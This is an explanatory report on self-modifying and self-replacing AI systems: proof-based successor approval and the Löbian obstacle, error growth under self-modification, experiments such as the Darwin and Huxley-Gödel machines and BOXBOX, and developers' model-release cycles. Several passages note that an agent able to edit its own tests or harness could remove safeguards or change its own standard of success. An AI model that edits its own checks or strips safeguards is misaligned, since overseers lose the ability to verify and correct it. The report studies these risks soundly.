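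For a model with 32 layers, such a cache might store two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes a number, that is 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. The usual solution is to discard the cache and have the new model process the text again. At an illustrative 10,000 tokens a second, this takes ten seconds for one conversation of that length, but almost 17 hours of one machine's time for a service with 6,000 such conversations open.

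Many agents keep a searchable store of notes, in which a model converts each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To find a relevant note, the agent converts its question the same way and looks for the nearest match. If a new model converts the question but an old one converted the notes, the distances between the question's numbers and the notes' numbers may be meaningless, and the search may then return irrelevant notes without any sign of an error. The agent has to convert every note again with the new model, which it can do only if it kept the original text.

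Plain text is the easiest memory to hand over, because any later language model can read it. But a note may suit only the model that wrote it. If a forecasting model tended to overestimate evening demand, it might leave an instruction to subtract 5%. A new model without that tendency would understand the note, follow it, and underestimate demand.

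## How can a system tell that its successor will carry on the same task?

If the grid program's successor cut the emergency reserve, tests would reveal the cut only if they included an emergency that required the missing reserve. A proof could cover every emergency, so several theorists have studied what an agent would have to prove about a successor before handing over to it, and whether any agent could prove it.

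### A proposer that nobody has to trust

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback policy f and a "suggester", which looks for something better. The suggester may be very capable, but the design does not rely on it being right. After each observation o, it either gives up or returns an action a with a formal proof that

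EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it does what the fallback policy recommends.

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, because the verifier only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. The suggester can therefore be a huge program that nobody understands, while the verifier stays small. A bad suggester wastes time but cannot make the agent do worse than its fallback, provided that the axioms are true and EU measures what the designers want. Fallenstein and Soares suggest doing nothing as the fallback. That would be dangerous for the grid program, so it would have to fall back on its present routine for calculating set points.

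### Why the agent cannot approve a successor like itself

Suppose that action a installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy f′. The old agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because they depend on observations and proposals that do not exist yet. It can try a more general argument, which starts with a proof that a successor that always followed f′ would do at least as well as the present fallback f. It then confirms from the successor's code that the successor departs from f′ only when it has a valid proof that the departure is at least as good. If f is worth 0.60 and f′ is worth 0.62, the successor's later proposals might raise its value to 0.70 but could not lower it below 0.62.

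The designers would use the same argument to justify the original agent. It includes a step from "the successor has a proof of this" to "this is true". The designers can take that step because they believe that the axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true. The agent has to take it inside its own formal theory, T. If the successor uses a theory T′, then T must prove, for every statement φ of the relevant kind,

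if T′ proves φ, then φ

Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the natural choice, which is to let the successor keep the same theory, so that T′ = T. The theorem says that, for any sentence φ, a theory that proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ" also proves φ.

To see why, take a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then φ". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by the same trick that lets a program print its own text. Suppose that T proves the principle that its proofs of φ are correct, and reason inside T:

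1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S. Together these give a proof of φ.
2. By the principle, φ is then true. So if T proves S, then φ.
3. That is exactly what S means, so T has now proved S.
4. T can confirm that it has proved S, and φ follows.

The argument also works if φ is "0 = 1" or "shutting down every power station is at least as good as the fallback". An agent that fully trusted its own theory could therefore prove that any action is acceptable, and its verifier would approve everything. Without that trust, the agent cannot complete the argument for its successor, even if the only change is a harmless speed-up. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Limited computing power does not avoid the obstacle, since Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem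 and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

The obstacle applies to successors that will act on proofs of their own. An agent can still approve a fixed program if it can prove directly what that program does. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the obstacle too, and that it has a further difficulty because it must prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that carrying on would lead it to a contradiction, from which it could "prove" that the best possible policy is acceptable and adopt it. It therefore cannot prove that any switch is strictly better than carrying on.

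### The button that is never pressed

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple case to show what can go wrong if designers simply let an agent trust its successors. The agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same position the next day. Pressing is worth 1, and the fallback policy is to press.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good. It concludes that someone will press the button eventually, so waiting today is also worth 1. The verifier only requires an action to be as good as the fallback, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way the next day and every day after, so it never presses the button and its utility is 0.

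An agent that uses ordinary set theory and has no special trust in its successors cannot complete this reasoning, so it presses the button, as it should. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent here, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not guarantee this. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system of probabilistic reasoning to get past the obstacle, and Fallenstein found that it had almost the same paradox.

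### Trust as a budget

One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

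If the grid program rewrote itself once a week, its seven rewrites would last seven weeks. The designers could start it at T₅₂₀ instead, which would last ten years, but they have to choose the number in advance. The program can't add rewrites later, because moving to a stronger theory would mean trusting proofs that its present theory cannot justify. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfying.

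They consider another of Fallenstein's results more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about a restricted class of statements. The indices now go up, so an agent using Tₙ can approve a successor using Tₙ₊₁, with no limit on the number of rewrites. The restricted class contains statements that something holds at every time step, provided a calculation can check any particular step. "The reserve never falls below 500 megawatts" could be such a statement if a program can calculate what happens in the environment. If the statement is false, checking some particular step will show it. "Someone will eventually press the button" is outside the class because no amount of waiting can prove it false.

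Comparisons of expected utility can fit into this class if later utility counts for less and a program can calculate all the quantities involved. To show that a new action is at least as good as the fallback, the agent adds, for every possible cut-off date, the utility the action earns by that date to the most it could earn afterwards. It then shows that this total is never less than what the fallback earns by any date. Discounting shrinks the most the action could still earn towards zero as the cut-off date moves later, so the comparison becomes exact in the limit.

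### Later attempts

Several later proposals use a toy problem in which a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program and every later program in any chain of successors should take the chocolate. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving in advance that the whole chain is safe. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor therefore has the program prove something weaker. Payor counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when a proof exists that the successor is good in the same sense. Theorists use "tiling" to mean a property that repeats from one version to the next.

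A program that accepts exactly those successors it can prove good satisfies this definition almost trivially, so it can accept a copy of itself. The program shows that a proof will exist when each successor arrives, without showing beforehand that every such proof is right. Payor admits that the solution is brittle. For instance, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, even though that successor seems harmless.

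In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an earlier forum post, the program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor cannot fail in fewer steps than the program itself can. A copy passes this test. The program takes the chocolate, so it cannot fail in one step. Its successor therefore cannot fail in one step either, so the program cannot fail in two, and so on. As in Payor's version, the conclusion depends on the axioms being sound, which people may believe but the program has not proved.

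In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used probabilistic reasoning, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Under strong assumptions, they proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you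 have found it.

The theorem gives an agent a reason to leave its later self alone, which is easier than approving a more capable successor. It also assumes away much of the shortage of computation that gives real systems a reason to change. Demski and colleagues regard that shortage as the central problem for a realistic theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026), a follow-up, allows the agent to misjudge its later choices. These errors add up instead of multiplying, so three errors of at most 0.01 weaken the conclusion by at most 0.03. If the agent keeps learning under suitable conditions, the average error falls towards zero.

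An agent can keep making serious mistakes even as the average approaches zero. If it went badly wrong at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 11 mistakes in its first 1,024 steps and 21 in its first million or so. If the agent can hand over control irreversibly, one such mistake might be too many. One participant in an online discussion of Demski's research programme, *seeking collaborators*, nevertheless gave up on the logical approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

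### Small errors that grow

We can't conclude much from these results about an agent that chooses well but not optimally. Everitt and colleagues had proved that an agent that starts out optimal makes only harmless changes to itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether an almost optimal agent makes almost harmless changes. They studied agents that have slightly wrong utility functions, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, discount the future too heavily, or know everything relevant but choose slightly worse actions than the best available. They found that only the last kind of error can grow through self-modification.

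Suppose that an agent's choices at the start are worth at most ε less than the best possible, and that it multiplies the value of utility by γ for each step of delay. By step t, its modified policy may be worse than the original one by as much as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that the whole future can be worth when each step yields between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 10. A loss of 1 from step 45 onwards is discounted to 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, at the start. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it may adopt a policy that will cause that loss. From step 67, it could lose all future value and still be within the margin. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within the same margin at every step is never more than 0.01 short of the best it could do from that step.

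The maximum loss from errors of knowledge, by contrast, does not grow over time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still picks the best action according to that function, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that the function rates lower. If its utility is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and γ is again 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65.

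A loss can be large even if it does not grow. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 when the correct value is 0.99. It can have either one unit of utility at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and one unit at every step after that. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second is worth 93.2.

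Tětek and colleagues describe a worst case and do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, runs forever, and is separate from its environment. They also assume that its utility function and beliefs take no account of self-modification as such, that its errors never exceed a fixed bound, and that nobody corrects it. The last assumption fails if operators can reverse a bad change. If the operators discount the future as heavily as the agent does, a total loss at step 67 is a loss of only 0.01 by their own standard. But designers may discount the future only because planning further ahead would take too much computation. Heavier discounting then saves computation but lets the agent's purpose drift faster. With γ = 0.9, a total loss becomes possible at step 67, compared with step 918 when γ = 0.99.

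### When is it still the same system?

All these tests assume that something stays fixed while the system changes, such as a utility function or a definition of "good". *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. Whether it remains the same ship depends on whether one looks at its material, form or function. For ordinary software, people outside the system settle the question of identity with version records, release procedures and cryptographic signatures. A system that can edit its own tests may remove the fixed standard they depend on.

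Perrier treats updating a system and testing its identity as two operations and asks whether their order matters. Suppose the grid program counts as the same program if it keeps 500 megawatts in reserve, and an update lowers both the reserve and the figure in the test to 300. The updated program fails the old test but passes the revised one. Perrier leaves open whether some standard could survive every such update, but shows that it would have to meet extra conditions that an arbitrary standard will not. Without such a standard, the system is the same only relative to whatever someone has decided to hold fixed. This gives the grid's operators a reason to keep the 500-megawatt test where the program cannot edit it.

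### The price of a proof

Even a proof that avoids all these obstacles takes a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about two lines of code verified per person per working day. If the grid program changed 100 lines of its code a week, verifying the changes at that rate would take about ten people working full time.

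AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is typically about 600,000 lines long. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed.

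This is close to the suggester-verifier design, with a language model as the suggester. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the libraries do not act on proofs of their own.

Claude's proofs have a narrow scope, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that 239 test programs built from the libraries do not crash or misuse memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. A program that met this standard could still cut the grid's reserve. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce,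 the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

A trained neural network is harder still to verify. The code that runs it is ordinary software, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and Claude's methods could perhaps show that it does so without crashing. But that proof would hold for any set of weights, and whether the network keeps the reserve or cuts it depends on the weights, which come from training and not from a written design. To prove that the network keeps the reserve, someone would have to state the requirement in terms of its inputs and outputs and then show that billions of weights together satisfy it. People can at least write the requirement down when the inputs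 are numbers from meters, but nobody has a formula for which weather reports and maintenance notices describe an emergency.

The operators could instead put a short, verified program between the network and the power stations and have it refuse any set points that leave less than 500 megawatts in reserve. Each check would take little more than a few additions and a comparison, and the same program would work for every successor. But it would protect only the reserve, so a successor could still change any other part of the task.

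## What have self-modifying agents achieved, and at what cost?

Several coding agents can now rewrite their own harnesses, and the best-known one more than doubled its score on two standard programming tests. Unlike the original Gödel machine, these agents judge a change by trying the new version on a set of tasks, and these trials cost money.

### An archive of earlier versions

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a deliberately simple agent. It was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the code around the model.

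In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A version is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children, but even low-scoring versions have some chance, since a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their own parents.

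Each child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates attempt another 140. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included replacing a particular string instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

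The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to The Decoder, cost about $22,000 in model charges, or $275 per child. Rounds ran two at a time, so each took a little over eight hours on average. Newer models soon made the final score unremarkable. In a 2026 experiment, an agent built on GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of the full benchmark before it had changed itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

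The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a good coding score as a sign that an agent will also be good at rewriting itself. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, presents this as a result in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, writing that better performance on coding challenges "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parents with the best results that those parents' descendants later achieved. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Choosing parents by score can therefore favor agents whose descendants improve little and pass over mediocre agents whose descendants would excel.

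Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tests but its descendants pass only 10 of 40. Its pooled score is 22 out of 60, or 37%. Agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40, so its pooled score is 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate A higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would rate B higher. The pooled score correlated at 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench. Its advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure shrank to 0.51 against 0.41 when Wang and colleagues gave every agent equal weight, however many tests it had taken.

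The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. At each step, it either creates one new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent only if the number of agents so far is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. An agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops being tested. If each new agent instead took the Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 tests, 13 agents would use almost all of the 800.

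The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench. After 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show that one agent is better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in running time, using 517 CPU-hours (hours of reserved processor time) against 1,231. Since both systems ran the same number of tests, much of the saving probably comes from starting a new job whenever a processor becomes free, instead of waiting for a whole batch. In a larger run with 8,000 tests, the agent built on GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full benchmark. That is about half the earlier gain from ten times as many tests, though from a higher starting point.

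### Most of the work is testing

A parent produces a child by editing its code once. The system then has to test the child on dozens of tasks, each of which may require many calls to the language model. If the system tested all 80 children in a Darwin Gödel Machine run on the first 60 tasks, it would make 80 edits and 4,800 task attempts.

If an agent solves half of 60 tests, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a child that scores five points above its parent may have done so by chance. A system needs nearly 400 independent trials of each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50% and 60%.

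Choosing the best of many uncertain scores also makes progress look larger than it is. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The initial agent scored 14% on both. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from luck or from changes that suited those 50 tasks.

One way to save money is to test fewer candidates. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an allocator to ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs in search of a high score. On its own, ShinkaEvolve fully tests every candidate that passes some basic checks. The allocator, another language model with a written strategy, can instead discard a candidate or, on some tasks, test it briefly first. In one of the two experiments, the candidates were harnesses for solving competition mathematics problems. A full test consisted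 of 90 attempts, three at each of 30 problems, and a brief test consisted of eight attempts.

Dai and colleagues had the system fully test a random 30% of the candidates that the allocator rejected, because without those scores the allocator could not detect when it had discarded good candidates. The allocator revised its strategy as results came in. Early in the mathematics runs, it ordered many brief tests and discarded nothing outright, but it discarded most candidates later, when improvements had become rare.

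EvoAlloc reached ShinkaEvolve's final score with 59–82% fewer full tests and 61–89% fewer tokens, counting the tokens its allocator used. These figures come from five runs on each of two tasks, one of which was packing 26 circles into a square. The mathematics harnesses were scored on the same 30 problems that guided the search, so they may do less well on new ones.

The savings also leave out the work of producing the 50 example results from earlier ShinkaEvolve runs that Dai and colleagues used to write the first strategy. A mathematics run was limited to 75 full tests in total. Producing 50 examples for a single run would cancel most or all of the saving, but a laboratory that runs many searches could reuse them.

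Running an agent for longer does not necessarily improve its results. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 the data and code from five recent machine-learning papers, without the papers' own solutions, and asked it to beat the existing methods. Each run had one graphics processor, 12 hours and $10 for the language model. Progress levelled off after about nine hours. Extending the best run on each problem by another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. The agent spent most of the extra time retrying failed steps.

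Running more experiments in parallel did not help either. In one run, an agent that could start several experiments at once mistook empty logs for failures and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes. Nine hours should not be taken as a general limit on self-improvement, though, because there were only three runs per problem, only one of the 15 beat the existing methods, and the agent could not change its own harness. An agent that could repair its way of working might have kept going longer.

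### Changing in the middle of a task

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines avoid most of the difficulties of replacing a running system. The parent stays in the archive while its child runs in a sandbox, where it cannot damage anything outside. If the child is broken, the system ignores it and tries another. No users are waiting for service, no half-finished work has to be transferred, and a test that the agent cannot edit fixes the agent's purpose. Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect forecast of how well an agent's descendants will do is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices, but only if the final agent is all that counts and every test is repeatable. Under those conditions an agent loses no reward while it searches, so its service floor is zero and it can put its whole budget into improvement.

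Keeping the weights fixed also prevents the agent from forgetting old skills through training. It limits how far the agent can change, but a better harness can remain useful after the model it was built for is replaced. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial harness solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved harness solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved harness raised the score only from 23% to 33%. An operator who replaces the model may therefore keep much of the gain from earlier self-modification, but has to test how much.

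Some agents change themselves while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program in memory as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while solving a software problem. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, measured whether such changes are worth interrupting the work. Their agent had four hours to make a real software project run faster without breaking it.

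When the agent decides that its harness is hindering its work, it calls a tool that pauses the task. A separate program, the kernel, preserves the agent's work record, files and open terminal session. The agent reviews what has gone wrong and may edit any part of the harness. For example, it might combine a series of commands it keeps repeating into a single tool. The kernel then checks the new harness, loads it and reconnects it to the saved state. If the new harness fails, the kernel restores the old one. The kernel does much the same job as the small fixed driver in Kitsune.

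Tan and colleagues compared this method with three others, using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 50 projects with three runs each:

| When the harness changes | Average speed-up of the software | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.44 times | $23.22 |
| Beforehand, using other projects | 1.28 times | $24.56 |
| Between attempts at the same project | 1.54 times | $12.98 |
| During the task, when the agent chooses | 1.70 times | $16.43 |

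Revising the harness beforehand gave worse results than leaving it alone, and the $24.56 does not include the cost of that preparation. Changes that helped with one project often did not help with the next. Over the last two hours, the agent with a fixed harness rose from 1.41 to 1.44, while the agent that could revise its harness rose from 1.53 to 1.70. This supports the suspicion that some plateaus come from the harness and not from the model.

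The agent typically reviewed its harness five times in a run. The reviews accounted for a median of 2.1% of the time, or about five minutes out of 240, and 13.8% of the model cost. Since ordinary work stops during a review, f = 1 in the break-even formula, and the agent recovers the five minutes if the reviews make the other 235 just over 2% more productive. On a sample of 14 projects, reviews gave a speed-up of 1.58 at a cost of $15.07 when the agent chose their timing, compared with 1.51 and $21.58 when they came at fixed half-hour intervals.

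BOXBOX preserves the agent's state but interrupts its work. The interruption is harmless when the only deadline is four hours away, but the grid program would need a second copy to take over during each review. Tan and colleagues describe the system as a research prototype because an agent that can edit its whole harness can remove safeguards as well as obstacles.

### Trials that wear out the machine

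This kind of experiment is convenient to run in software because a failed trial leaves nothing behind. Robots are different, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. A robot arm learning to grasp objects uses machine time on every attempt, and a person may have to put the object back afterwards. At two minutes each, 4,800 trials would occupy one arm for 160 hours. A laboratory can run software tests in parallel by renting more computers, but to run grasping trials in parallel it has to buy more arms.

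The conditions also change during the experiment. Grippers wear and sensors drift, so the last version may do worse than the first only because its gripper is more worn. Restoring old software does not repair an object the robot has broken. The scores are also less reliable, because a sensor may register a light touch as a firm hold. If the robot learns from that error, it will repeat the bad grasp on real hardware. Luo and colleagues also cite evidence that practice without supervision often brings only modest gains, which level off and may reverse. Simulation avoids much of the expense, but a change that works in simulation still has to work on the physical robot.

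### Better at the task, or better at improving?

An agent's score can rise even if its ability to make improvements stays the same. An experimenter can test whether that ability has grown by freezing the improver and checking whether the score then rises less.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the initial agent write every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Better coding agents therefore generally seem to have been better at rewriting coding agents. This is not very surprising, because editing a harness is a coding task. An agent that became better at reviewing research papers would have no such advantage. The agents also could not change the instructions for analysing test results or the method of choosing parents, so part of the improver was fixed in both cases.

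Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into one program and let the system edit both. They ran each experiment five times and reported medians. On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also tried two other tasks for 100 rounds. The system had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and to write reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training.

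Accuracy on the paper predictions rose from 0 to 71% with an editable improver but stayed at 0 with a frozen one. The initial agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so even its correct judgements received no credit. The result shows that the editable improver got past this obstacle and the frozen one usually did not. It is much weaker evidence of how fast each would improve an agent that already worked.

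The robot task is a fairer comparison because the initial agent sometimes succeeded. Its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with an editable improver, about twice the gain made with a frozen one, which reached 0.213. People also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the two new tasks, and it reached 59% and 0.348. These scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of the hyperagents, which had in effect adapted themselves.

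Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then froze improvers from the paper and robot experiments and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better agent for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver's median gain was 0, and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. Improvers that had been free to rewrite themselves made substantial gains. They had added general aids such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. A further check showed that nearly all the benefit came from the improver, not the task-solving code that came with it. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn to improve agents, although here too the original agent began with a score of 0 because of its output format.

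These gains are still not evidence of improvement that feeds on itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating progress, and Luo and colleagues found no study of physical robots that had isolated a gain from recursion. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round test. In the first round, what the improver has learned from past changes must help it make a better change. In the second, the improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. An experimenter could give the original and improved versions equal budgets to build another improver, then compare the two new improvers on a task that neither had seen. BOXBOX is suited to such a test because its agent uses each revised harness in later reviews. But its comparisons varied only when the agent could review its harness and how much it could edit, so they do not separate the effect of a better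 reviewer from that of a better harness.

A fair comparison also has to count the work of making the better improver. Suppose that 100 rounds of work produce an improver that can do in 50 rounds what the original does in 80. Each use saves 30 rounds, so the total savings exceed the 100 rounds spent making it only after the fourth use.

Even a successful test of this kind would rely on a fixed, outside standard for what counts as better. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement and distinguish it from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the standard. All the experiments described here are bounded. Chen and colleagues also found that systems improve most where the checks are most reliable. This makes programming a favourable case, because test suites give quick and fairly objective results.

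## How do AI developers build a new model while the current one keeps working?

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines changed only the code around a language model. AI companies replace the model itself, and they build the successor on other hardware while the current model keeps running. The current model writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers as they develop the successor, and it also serves customers, whose payments help fund that work.

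### From one model to the next

Developers first need hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a very large one two to three. A new chip factory took four to five years. Some projects go much faster. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies order hardware for later models while still training the current one, so these times do not simply add to the time each model takes.

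Research for a new model also starts long before training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. OpenAI released several other models during those two years, so its work on different generations must have overlapped.

The training run, the computation that sets the model's weights, has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The run has to be able to recover from interruptions, even though no customer depends on the new model yet. Meta reported that during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 in 2024, on as many as 16,384 chips, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the job, or about one every three hours. The system regularly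 saved its state, so the run could resume from the last copy.

Testing a model can take longer than training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. That figure is old, and developers can start using a new model before they release it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled its research staff about their work with Claude Mythos Preview, which selected outside organisations received in April. Cycle time runs until the improved system contributes to the next one, so it can end before any customer has seen the model.

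After the release, the old model usually stays in service for a while. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. During the overlap, customers can test whether instructions they wrote for the old model still work with the new one. The developer has to keep both models' weights loaded on its machines, even if few people still use the old model.

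### Who gets the computers?

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and training. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. These figures are two years old, but they suggest that a company's service floor can be much lower than the grid program's 0.75. Serving users also brings in money for more computers, whereas the grid program gets nothing extra for its set points.

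The share of computing hardware used for training can rise quickly. In 2025 OpenAI's total stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI thought that leading companies could increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their hardware. At those rates, training's share would rise from 10% to 23% after one year and 52% after two. After that, training could grow no faster than the whole stock unless the company cut its experiments or its service to users.

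Outsiders know little about how AI developers currently divide their compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies often devote a large part of it to experiments, but they list the division of research spending among the biggest unknowns in the field. They also separate the compute used for experiments from the compute AI agents use while doing research, and the latter was a small item in 2024.

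Internal use of AI is no longer small at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In October the figure was $2,400, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges customers, so these amounts are not what it actually spends. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that users at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day.

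The dollar figures also overstate the growth in activity. In August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October, they averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time nearly doubled, while the value of the median researcher's use quadrupled. OpenAI attributes the rising value partly to more expensive models and to changes in how the models and their harnesses behave.

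OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. People can overrate a tool they depend on, but the answer gives some idea of how much capacity researchers would want to divert to the current model.

### How much of the work does AI do?

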